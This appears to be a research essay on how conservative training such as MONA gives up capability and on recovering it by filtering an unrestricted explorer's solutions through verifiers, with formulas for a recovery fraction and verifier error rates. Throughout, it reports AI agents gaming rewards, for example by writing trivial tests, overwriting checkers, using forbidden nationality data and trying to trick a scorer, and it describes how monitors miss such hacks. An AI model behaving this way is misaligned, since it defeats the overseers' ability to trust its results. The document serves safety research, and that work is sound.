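# Recovering capability given up under cautious training, in domains with and without strong verifiers

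## How cautious training gives up capability, and how checked demonstrations could restore it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on it because it can produce skills that no human demonstrated. But when the score measures something slightly different from what the developers want, the agent tends to learn to cheat by exploiting the difference, and some of these exploits are too complicated for a human checker to follow.

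Conservative oversight rewards only behaviour that the overseer of the training understands and approves of, regardless of the result. It shuts out exploits that the overseer would have missed, but also good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. The loss is forgone capability, the legitimate performance that unrestricted training would have reached and cautious training did not. Vetted reintroduction is a proposal to recover some of it. A second model searches for strategies without the restriction, a checking procedure rejects the bad ones, and the cautious model learns from the rest. How much capability this can recover probably varies a great deal by subject. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for a business strategy or a judgement about which research question deserves a year's work.

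### Reward hacking in one step and in several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reward hacking as earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. This includes hacks that nobody notices. Sycophancy is a simple case in which a single undesired action earns an undeserved reward. Human raters prefer agreeable answers, so a chatbot learns to agree with them. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps in combination, none of which would have produced the high total reward alone.

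David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, described an example to Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. A language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for correct tests in the first step and for code that passes them in the second. Under ordinary training, the model drifts towards writing one trivial test, such as checking that an empty list gives zero, and then a program that always returns zero. The test is correct and the program passes it, so both steps earn reward even though the problem remains unsolved.

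Longer plans are harder to oversee because there are more of them and early steps can compromise the evaluation of later ones. A long enough plan can also lead the agent into situations no human has seen, where the overseer has little besides the score to judge by.

Developers mostly deal with hacks by changing the reward when they notice bad behaviour, which works only for the hacks they notice. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks that left room for cheating raised the hack rate of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 3% to 38% on a coding benchmark that exposes such behaviour. The experiments also included models trained on a written set of principles before the reinforcement learning. On another coding benchmark, automated monitors caught fewer of these models' hacks than of gpt-oss-20b's, which is a bad sign for any remedy that begins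 with detection.

### The MONA objective

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) aims to prevent multi-step hacks without anyone having to detect them. A blog post on MONA by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compares the agent behavior that humans can judge to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Much other research tries to widen the beam, whereas MONA leaves it unchanged and removes the agent's reason to step outside it.

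The mechanism is easiest to see beside the ordinary one. In standard reinforcement learning the agent's policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) solves

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\Big(r(s_i,\pi(s_i))+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average over the ways things might turn out. The sum does the work. It credits the present action with everything that the action later makes possible, and so training discovers plans. MONA deletes the sum and puts a judgement in its place:

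$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\big(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

The term $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much this action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but its foresight now comes from the overseer's opinion instead of experience of which actions helped.

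An example with invented numbers shows why MONA does not reward an agent for starting a long plan that the overseer doesn't approve of. Suppose action A achieves nothing by itself and looks pointless to the overseer, but makes possible a second action with a reward of 10. Action B is a sensible step that eventually leads to a reward of 3, and the overseer gives it an approval of 1. Without discounting, ordinary training credits A with 10 and B with 3, so the agent learns A. Under MONA, A scores 0 and B scores 1, so the agent learns B. The second action may still be worth 10 to an agent that reaches it, but training does not reward the agent for getting there. The result is the same whether the 10 stands for a disabled sensor or a real discovery.

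Farquhar and colleagues also state the point as a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, whereas a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control only the current situation, reward and approval. Because approval is still included, the agent may gain by making a single action look better than it is, so MONA does not reduce sycophancy. Farquhar and colleagues are betting that humans can judge one step more reliably than a long sequence, and that one step does less damage.

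The guarantee holds only if approval reflects how good an action seems before its results are known. The paper describes a range of ways to give approval. At the cautious end, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. A looser version, which the authors expect often to be the right one, asks how useful the action seems given that the agent will carry on. Further along, the overseer consults a prediction market or runs the plan in a simulator. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Measured reward tends to rise along this range, and protection tends to fall. In one of the authors' experiments, hacking returned once approval came from playing the task out to its end.

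Filan raised a problem in the middle of that range. An overseer might correctly foresee that a plan will produce an attractive result but fail to foresee the objectionable methods it will use. His example was an AI that sets up an opaque optimiser, such as a program or a company, to pursue a goal. The overseer approves of the goal but cannot picture how the optimiser will pursue it. Lindner agreed that this is the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he had no general answer to it. MONA therefore narrows the problem of oversight considerably but does not remove it.

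### Move 37 and the price of caution

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns only what its overseer can endorse will miss excellent strategies that the overseer cannot understand. They present the choice as a trade-off between novel excellence and evidence of safety. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because the move's foresight surprised the humans who would have had to approve it.

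They add that AlphaGo's strange Move 37 could be trusted because the rules of Go settle who won, so the reward is perfectly specified. Where the reward may be wrong, an incomprehensible strategy that scores well could be a good one that humans never found, or a bad one whose score is wrong because the situation is unfamiliar. They do not think humans can generally tell which. Move 37 therefore illustrates the loss of capability in a domain where that loss would be unusually easy to repair.

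It is debatable whether Move 37 illustrates the loss well. Filan, who follows computer Go, noted that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and that the commentators found it unusual but seemed to partly understand it. He guessed that a strong amateur would have rated the move low but that a top professional might have rated it high. He thought some opening moves that later programs introduced were better examples, because their merit appears only after about ten more moves. Lindner conceded that a panel of experts might have approved Move 37, but maintained that some exceptional moves would still be out of reach.

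I would not call this a quibble about Go.

The disagreement matters beyond Go because it implies that the capability given up depends on the overseer, so the same training run gives up less when a better judge supplies the approval. MONA also does not limit an agent to strategies its overseer could have invented. Lindner observed that he often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea that he would never have had himself. The agent loses only the strategies whose value the overseer cannot see even after being shown the proposal and given time to think.

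In 2025 the authors advised against training the systems of that time with MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm, developers could probably still detect and patch hacks, and better monitoring was an easier first step. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all. In the comments on the blog post, one co-author added that there was not much serious reward hacking, let alone multi-step hacking.

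That last premise now looks outdated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked out a universal cheat for a security test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick its scorer into accepting it. This is evidence that elaborate, extended attempts to fool a scorer now happen, but not that MONA would have stopped them or that its benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks.

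### Vetted reintroduction in five steps

If cautious training does give up capability, a developer who has used it will want to know which of the strategies missing from the model were good.

1. Explore. Developers train an explorer, a separate model under ordinary reinforcement learning with no restriction on its planning, and collect the solutions it finds. They assume that it sometimes cheats. They keep it contained and use it for nothing else.
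2. Check. A verifier, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate (a proof checker, a test suite, a simulator, a judge), goes through the collection and rejects what fails.
3. Select. From the accepted solutions, developers choose those that the cautious model cannot already produce and has some chance of learning. They drop any solution whose working shows a hack in spite of the passing result.
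4. Teach. The cautious model learns to reproduce the chosen solutions, a form of training known as supervised fine-tuning.
5. Re-test. On fresh problems, developers measure the recovery fraction, which is the share of the forgone capability that has returned, and look for hacking that has returned along with it.

This would be almost routine in Go. The explorer plays millions of games, the rules determine who won each one, and the cautious player studies winning games that contain moves its overseer would have rated poorly. The overseer can study these games too, and may come to approve of such moves.

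A developer with a verifier this good could train the main model against it directly, and for Go that is a reasonable alternative. In other domains, training on checked demonstrations has some advantages. The main model is never rewarded for finding the verifier's weaknesses, because it copies a fixed set of examples, which people can inspect for as long as they like before the main model trains on them. The check can also be slow and resource-intensive, since it runs once on each candidate and does not have to keep pace with a training run. This separation is only partial, however, because the explorer does search hard, and if its reward resembles the verifier's test, its solutions will already have adapted to whatever that test overlooks. It seems wise to make the explorer's reward as different from the verifier's test as possible.

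Checking outcomes is also in tension with MONA's own logic, because MONA keeps outcomes out of the training signal and a verifier that looks at them brings them back through the choice of examples. This approach therefore depends on a strong verifier, one that rarely accepts bad candidates, even ones optimised to pass, and that covers what matters about the result. Even a small error rate can do a lot of harm. Suppose an explorer produces 50 good solutions and 10,000 exploits, and the verifier accepts every good solution and 1% of the exploits. The accepted set then holds 50 good solutions and 100 exploits, so two-thirds of the cautious model's training examples would teach cheating that its original training had kept out.

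### Evidence for the parts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that takes a conservatively trained model through all five steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the closest follow-up to MONA, is a small study in one of the original paper's toy environments, where an agent pushes boxes around a grid past a camera. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with classifiers that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no hacking and achieved the intended behaviour 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval, and Heath names capability recovery under safe oversight as the key open bottleneck. However, a perfect overseer would have approved the missing behaviour, so the gap is not forgone capability in the sense used here. Heath's runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has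 few chances to hack. Heath's proposed remedy is a better approval model, without an explorer.

*TREK* (2026) addresses the steps of checking and selecting demonstrations. It describes a method in which a student model learns only from teacher solutions that pass a verifier, ranked by the probability the student already assigns to the text. The paper acknowledges that this filtering is only as informative as the verifier. It also presents the exclusion of unverified solutions as more a practical choice than a necessity, because failed attempts may contain useful ideas but are often so far from what the student would write that training on them becomes unstable. This suggests that the explorer's most unfamiliar solutions, those like AlphaGo's Move 37, may also be the hardest to teach.

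*Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every hacking example from a fine-tuning set, as a working filter would, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward settled at about 0.78. This required knowing which examples were hacks, and in many domains that knowledge is scarce.

The LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still increase a model's tendency to hack. Half of the reasoning traces in the data mentioned a test case, and in 32% the model stated an intention to pass the tests. A correct solution can evidently still reflect the habits of a model that was thinking about the grader, so the selection step has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

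*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) offers a loose parallel to the division of labour between a free searcher and a restricted model. A model trained to be both correct and easy to check solved 22.3% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while a solver trained only for correctness solved 57.0%. When a second model translated the solver's answers into checkable form, the pair solved 56.9%. The result supports the idea of separating the two jobs, but it does not test whether teaching can transfer the skill, because no restricted model learned from the solver and the solver had to remain in the system.

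A model can be retaught a lost skill, at least on a small scale. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) followed a model through successive rounds of training on question answering in Indian languages. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, was 50.44 after the first round and fell to 17.67 after a second round with a different reward. Training on the earlier version's outputs raised the score to 47.13, recovering about 90% of the loss. The paper says this was not a restoration, since the answers stayed longer than the earlier version's. The experiment used no verifier, and cautious oversight had not caused the loss. Recovering something a model could do a few rounds ago may well also be easier than teaching it something it never learned.

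A student may also pick up bad behaviour that does not appear in its demonstrations. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers steered a model to cheat at a chess task that can only be won by cheating, then trained copies of the original model solely on number sequences that the cheater had generated. These students hacked in 58.3% of chess episodes, against at most 10.9% for the untrained model and the control students. A verifier checking the number sequences would have found nothing wrong with them. The set-up favoured the effect because teacher and student shared a base model. The students also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position, which carry more information than plain text. An explorer and a cautious model could easily share a base model too. Developers could choose different base models and teach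 from text alone, but the re-test would still have to look for cheating in tasks unrelated to the demonstrations.

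## Measuring what was given up

The recovery fraction is hard to measure because an unrestricted model can outscore a cautious one by being better at the task or by being better at exploiting flaws in the scoring, and a single measured gap combines both. Only the difference in task ability is a loss, so a developer who tries to close the whole gap will also teach the cautious model to exploit those flaws.

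### The recovery fraction

Let $U$ be the score of a model trained without the restriction, $C$ the score of the conservatively trained model, and $P$ the score of that same conservative model after re-teaching. All three have to be legitimate scores, which give no credit for exploits or for the use of forbidden information. The recovery fraction is

$$R=\frac{P-C}{U-C}$$

$R$ is the capability regained divided by the capability given up. Suppose the cautiously trained model scores $C=60$, the unrestricted model scores $U=80$, and the re-taught model scores $P=76$. Cautious training gave up 20 points and re-teaching regained 16, so $R=0.8$. $R$ is negative if re-teaching lowered the score and exceeds 1 if the re-taught model outscores the unrestricted one. If $U=C$, $R$ is undefined because no capability was given up.

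Raw scores can make the same formula badly misleading. Suppose exploits add 15 points to the unrestricted model's raw score, taking it to 95. An honest re-taught model at 76 then appears to have recovered only 16 of 35 points, a fraction of 0.46. If it learns some of the exploits and its raw score rises to 90, the fraction rises to 0.86. Adjusting the procedure to raise the raw fraction will therefore tend to select for cheating.

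Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) defined a ratio of the same form, "performance gap recovered", in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses it. The OpenAI team had a small model label training examples for a much larger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Their floor is the small model's own performance, and their ceiling is the large model's performance after training on correct labels. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged it to make confident predictions. Results were much poorer on reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, so a fraction measured in one domain is a weak guide to another.

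The recovery fraction uses the cautious model's score as its floor, so all three scores should come from the same base model and the same problems. The explorer's own score is a poor substitute for $U$ if the explorer was built on a different base model, because a stronger explorer could lift $P$ above anything that unrestricted training of the original model would have reached. Re-teaching is also extra training, which may raise the score by itself. Suppose the same number of training steps on solutions the overseer already approved of would have raised the cautious model's score from 60 to 66. The explorer's demonstrations would then account for only 10 of the 16 points gained.

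### Higher reward, worse code

The test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how far raw reward can mislead. This was the set-up in Lindner's example, where an agent writes tests and then code to pass them. The agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a fixed copy of the same model scored the agent's ten tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. Each problem also came with ten to twenty high-quality tests, which the researchers held out to measure how good the code was.

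Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards here, and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second step's reward. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and writing a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward but did worse on the held-out tests.

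On legitimate scores, $U$ was therefore below $C$, so the recovery fraction no longer measures recovery. With invented scores of $U=50$, $C=60$ and $P=66$, the fraction is −0.6 even though the model has improved.

Cautious training may still give up some capability in programming. The experiment compared two agents that both had the loophole open, and the ordinary agent spent much of its training learning to cheat. Its held-out score is therefore weak evidence of what unrestricted training could achieve with tests that can't be cheated, which is the $U$ a developer needs.

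The prompt also complicates the measurement. Gemini had already trained so much on similar problems that more training would not have improved its raw performance, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected exploration and learning. Some of the MONA agent's improvement probably came from no longer holding back a skill it already had.

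### A gap made of forbidden information

In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent made more decisions that matched the correct labels, but none of its advantage was worth recovering. The agent read an invented loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that they knew how well a fair decision-maker could do. They first marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of these labels. Only then did they assign nationality, making every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Cash flow therefore agreed with the label 70% of the time and nationality agreed with it always. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without nationality was

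$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The MONA agent reached roughly this ceiling. The ordinary agent went well past it towards a perfect score, even though a monitor penalised references to nationality and found almost none. To confirm where the advantage came from, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, which left the correct answer the same. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, and the MONA agent's did not change.

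The gap between near-perfect accuracy and about 70% thus came from information the agent was not supposed to use. On legitimate scores, $U$ and $C$ were both about 70, so no legitimate capability was lost. A developer who used raw scores would see a 30-point loss and conclude that a model re-taught to 85% had recovered half of it, even though the model could have reached 85% only by discriminating.

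Real lending records are harder to interpret because nobody knows how accurate a fair decision could be, and part of a gap in accuracy might come from legitimate patterns that the overseer had missed. Changing an applicant's nationality, the forbidden feature, and checking whether the score changes would still help. But this test would miss the use of postcodes or surnames, which can carry much of the same information.

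### Finding a legitimate ceiling

One way to estimate $U$ is to close the loophole and train without restriction. *Steering RL Training*, a blog post that benchmarks remedies for reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming puzzles in an environment where the model could replace the function that checked its answers. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After training with no remedy, it hacked 79% of the time. The post also trained the same model on the same puzzles with the loophole closed and compared every remedy with this baseline, measuring coding performance on problems that had no loophole.

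Most of the remedies used a monitor to flag suspected hacks. The authors either subtracted reward from flagged answers (a "penalty") or left them out of the training update ("screening"). Both methods are looser than conservative oversight, because the model still earns reward for anything the monitor doesn't flag. But when the monitor flags honest work, it withholds reward from good solutions, much as an overseer does when they fail to see a solution's merit.

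Models trained with less accurate monitors tended to perform worse at coding. The correlation between monitor accuracy and final coding performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. The authors attribute this to false alarms, which leave fewer examples to learn from under screening and, under penalties, may discourage whatever was good about an honest answer. At equal accuracy, screening reduced performance slightly less than penalties did, a difference of about 2.3%.

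Models trained under the benchmark's language-model judge learned considerably less about coding than those trained under a perfect monitor. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It identified hacks with 67% accuracy in advance tests but only about 50% during training. It still caught 85–95% of the hacks, so most of its errors must have been false alarms.

Accuracy is a crude measure of a monitor's quality, though. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time, yet models penalised based on its output did not hack at all in the final evaluation. A monitor artificially degraded to 90% accuracy let hacking through at an average rate of 15%. There was no statistically significant relationship between accuracy and the amount of hacking, but three runs per setting could easily have been too few to detect one.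 In these experiments, a poor monitor reduced coding skill more consistently than it let hacking through.

With a perfect monitor, both penalties and screening unexpectedly led to better coding than the loophole-free baseline. The authors suspect that the baseline model may have been trying something like overriding the tests even when this could not work, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning. Closing the known loophole did not give the highest legitimate score that training could reach, so a developer who used this baseline as $U$ would underestimate what cautious training had given up.

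Evaluations of the most capable models may still have loopholes. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

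The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a wide confidence interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because this removed all the data on several informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have.

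This uncertainty would carry over into the recovery fraction. Suppose a cautious version of such a model had a horizon of 5 hours and re-teaching raised it to 9. $R$ is 0.63 if $U$ is 11.3 hours, 0.06 if $U$ is 71 hours, and below 0.02 if $U$ is 270 hours. One could argue for measuring horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. The three values then become 0.72, 0.22 and 0.15, a narrower spread but still too wide for a developer to know whether re-teaching had mostly worked.

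### Poor oversight and short training

A low score for a cautiously trained model may have little to do with caution. In principle, MONA need not lose any performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the reward that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ would go on to earn,

$$r^{A}(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\pi^*}(s_{i+1})\big]$$

then an agent that looks only one step ahead will also act optimally. $V_{\pi^*}$ here is the expected total of future rewards, so the sum that MONA deletes from the agent's objective comes back through the overseer's forecast. If the forecast instead assumes that an expert will finish the task, the agent does at least as well as the expert. With perfect training, the loss in reward therefore lies somewhere between zero and the distance from the expert to the optimum.

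These results concern the reward as written, and if that reward is faulty, an ideal forecast of it would bring the hacks back too. In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, where an agent can block a camera and score twice, the researchers avoided this by computing approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. They then added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer. With more noise, the one-step agent did the task less consistently, and recovering good performance took a longer planning horizon. Longer horizons also made hacking more likely, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave strong performance without hacking. This is a fairly direct measurement of the capability lost to poor oversight, though only in a gridworld of sixteen squares.

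In the same gridworld, Heath reported 99.9% intended behaviour with ideal approval and 11.9% with learned approval, but this gap is not a reliable measure of what is lost by using a realistic overseer. The 99.9% comes from reference data released with MONA, from training runs of about a million steps, whereas the 11.9% comes from a single run of 1,536 steps. The learned overseer was also very simple. It subtracted one classifier's predicted probability of hacking from another's predicted probability of good behaviour, and it was trained on only 512 examples.

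A fair comparison would train agents for the same number of steps under ideal approval and the learned overseer, either 1,536 or a million. Heath says that longer training might improve performance or bring back hacking, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. In the same reference data, the agent fully trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had a hacking rate of 91.5% and an intended-behaviour rate of 7.7%, so even the barely trained agent under the learned overseer showed the intended behaviour more often.

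### Measuring without a verifier

The experiments with clear answers all had a definitive way to check performance, such as hidden tests, a dataset with a known fair ceiling, or a gridworld whose designers knew the right move. In an open-ended domain such as business strategy, a judge has to assign the scores, and the recovery fraction is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes.

If each of the invented scores of 60, 80 and 76 could be wrong by 2 points in either direction, $R$ could lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Two points is about one standard error for a pass rate on 500 problems, the size of the evaluation set in MONA's programming experiment, so errors of this size are normal even with a good verifier. If each score could be wrong by 10 points, the true difference between $U$ and $C$ could be anything from 0 to 40. When the possible error in that difference exceeds the difference itself,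 the scores can't show whether cautious training gave up any capability, so $R$, the fraction of the loss recovered, has no meaning.

More samples and more judges reduce random error. They do not reduce bias, which is the more serious problem here. If a judge misjudges the three models by $b_U$, $b_C$ and $b_P$ points on average, the measured fraction is

$$\hat R=\frac{(P-C)+(b_P-b_C)}{(U-C)+(b_U-b_C)}$$

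If a judge overrates all three models equally, the biases cancel, but there are good reasons to expect unequal biases. Unrestricted training on a judge's scores teaches a model what impresses that judge, which raises $b_U$. However, a judge with the same limits as the overseer will underrate the strategies that cautious training gave up, which lowers $b_U$. If the judge gives no credit for the 20 points in the example, the unrestricted model appears to score 60, and the developer concludes that cautious training sacrificed no capability.

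Burns and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They note that there will be no correct labels for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate, and they used correct labels only for their experiment. Developers could test vetted reintroduction in a similar way by taking a domain like programming, hiding the test suite from everyone involved in training, running the whole procedure with human or model judges, and using the tests only at the end to compute $R$.

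That would measure how well judges can guide recovery where the answer is available, but the result might not carry over to strategy or research. Burns and colleagues list as one limitation of their work that their models had already seen human-level performance in their training text, which may have made the skill artificially easy to draw out. Strategies that no human understands would presumably be missing from that text.

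A coarse standard of success can hide real changes even when the judge is accurate. Suppose a research plan is useful only if it meets ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with probability $q$, so the chance of a useful plan is $q^{10}$. Suppose also that cautious training leaves $q$ at 0.70, re-teaching raises it to 0.85, and unrestricted training would have reached 0.95. The recovery fraction is then 0.6 when measured by requirements met. When measured by useful plans, the three scores are about 3%, 20% and 60%, so the fraction is only 0.3.

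When a model's skill is low, judging only whether its plans are usable can miss a large improvement. Suppose a useful plan must meet ten independent requirements, and the model's chance of meeting each one rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Less than 1% of its plans will be useful even after the improvement, so someone who reads twenty of them and asks whether any is usable will probably see no progress. If unrestricted training would have raised the chance only to 0.65, the same reader would probably see no loss from cautious training either. Giving credit for each requirement met would reveal both differences, provided that someone can list the requirements that matter and judge each one reliably. Even then, a plan that meets nine of the ten may be worthless if the missing one was essential.

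## Judging whether a verifier is strong enough

A verifier should cover what matters before it is used to train a cautious model. If it checks only nine of a research plan's ten requirements, it will accept every plan that fails only the tenth. It should also rarely accept bad candidates or reject good ones, and be cheap and fast enough to run on everything the explorer submits. Finally, its mistakes should be independent of the explorer, meaning that the explorer has not learned to exploit them and does not share the blind spots that cause them.

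Few verifiers do well on all five criteria. A small test suite runs in seconds but may check almost nothing. Waiting ten years to see how a policy turned out covers nearly everything, but the result comes too late to use in training.

### The share of accepted demonstrations that are good

Let $p$ be the share of the explorer's candidates that are good. Let $t$ be the true acceptance rate, the share of good candidates that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate, the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Out of $N$ candidates, the verifier accepts $ptN$ good ones and $(1-p)fN$ bad ones, so the share of accepted demonstrations that are good is

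$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose 5% of the candidates are good, and the verifier accepts 90% of those and a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. About 98% of the accepted demonstrations are good if $f$ is 0.001, but only about 19% are if $f$ is 0.2. At 0.2, the verifier rejects 80% of bad candidates, but because they outnumber good ones nineteen to one, it still accepts about four times as many bad candidates as good ones.

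With $t$ fixed at 0.9, the share of accepted demonstrations that are good comes out as follows.

| Good candidates ($p$) | $f=0.001$ | $f=0.01$ | $f=0.05$ | $f=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 5% | 98% | 83% | 49% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 31% | 8% | 2% |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for vetted reintroduction. Developers drop solutions that the cautious model can already produce, which leaves harder problems that the explorer will often fail at too. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be inadequate for the ones that remain. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the explorer makes 1,000 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve, all of them are bad, and a verifier with $f=0.001$ will accept at least one with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

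False rejections do less damage to the purity of the set. If $t$ fell from 0.9 to 0.3 with $p=0.05$ and $f=0.001$, 94% of the accepted demonstrations would still be good, though developers would have a third as many good ones. But false rejections are unlikely to be random. A verifier built around familiar solutions will tend to reject unfamiliar ones, which are the ones developers are trying to recover.

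The same quantities determine how much checking is needed. Developers need on average $1/(pt)$ checks for each good demonstration, which is 22 when $p$ is 5% and 222 when it is 0.5%. If each check takes an expert an hour, 222 is a lot. A verifier too weak to be the only check can still help if it is quick to run and filters candidates before the expert reads them. When $p$ is 5%, one with $f=0.2$ would leave the expert about 5 candidates to read per good demonstration instead of 22.

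### Why exploits get through more often after optimisation

$f$ depends on the mix of bad candidates as well as on the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 0.1% of ordinary mistakes and 90% of a certain kind of exploit. If exploits make up 1% of the bad candidates, $f$ is about 1%. If they make up half, $f$ for the same verifier is about 45%. With $p=0.05$ and $t=0.9$, that change reduces the good share of the accepted set from 83% to under 10%.

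Reinforcement learning pushes the mix in this direction when the explorer's reward resembles the verifier's test. Training makes ordinary mistakes rarer because they receive no reward. But exploits receive as much reward as good solutions, so training will make them more common if they are easier for the explorer to produce.

To measure $f$, developers need a sample of bad candidates from the trained explorer. If the verifier rejects all 3,000 bad candidates in a sample, they can be about 95% confident that $f$ is below 0.1% for candidates of that kind. A sample of ordinary bugs would show only how the verifier handles ordinary bugs, and in the example above it would suggest an $f$ of 0.1% when the true figure was 45%. Developers also need a more accurate method than the verifier for deciding which of the explorer's candidates are bad. That method will be slower or more laborious than the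 verifier, since otherwise they would use it as the verifier.

A second verifier helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose two verifiers each have $t=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, and an output is accepted only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, the pair has $t=0.81$ and $f=0.04$, and with $p=0.05$ the share of accepted outputs that are good rises from 19% to 52%. If they make the same mistakes, the share stays at 19%. Judges built on the same base model may make many of the same mistakes, so ten of them may be little better than one.

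### Proof checkers, simulators and judges

A proof checker, such as Lean's, confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Barring bugs, the checker will reject an invalid proof however long the explorer searches, so $f$ is close to zero when the question is whether the proof establishes the formal statement. But the checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses what people meant.

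A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone wants four positive whole numbers with $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$, but leaves "positive" out of the formal statement. Setting all four to zero then gives a valid proof of an uninteresting fact. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. An explorer under pressure to prove things will find such gaps, so it should not write the statements it proves. People can write and check a statement before the search starts, because it is usually much shorter than the proof. Formal checking also rejects good ideas that nobody has managed to formalise, and formalising them can take far longer than running the checker.

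A simulator models only what its builders put into it. An explorer designing bridges in a simulator that leaves out wind would find some that are too light to withstand it. It might also find designs that score better because of rounding errors in the simulator's arithmetic. Ordinary designs would seldom expose either problem, so a simulator's good record on past designs is weak evidence that it will judge designs from a long search correctly. A second simulator with separately written code would catch some of the errors, and building a few of the accepted designs would catch more.

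Human and model judges can in principle consider everything that matters, including things nobody thought to test for. Their weakness is reliability. The language-model judge in the benchmark of remedies for reward hacking caught 85–95% of hacks, so its false acceptance rate on hacks was 5–15%. With $p=0.05$ and $t=0.9$, between 24% and 49% of what it accepted would be good. Its many false alarms suggest that $t$ is well below 0.9, which would lower both figures. Judges also read what the explorer wrote, so the explorer can learn to write whatever impresses them. A rubric that splits the judgement into separate criteria may reduce this problem, but it also gives the explorer a list of criteria to satisfy.

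### Test suites that accept wrong code

Test suites fall between proof checkers and judges, and several audits of the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks show how test suites fail in practice. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report or request along with the project's code, writes a patch (a change to the code), and passes if the patch passes tests the model has not seen. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699.

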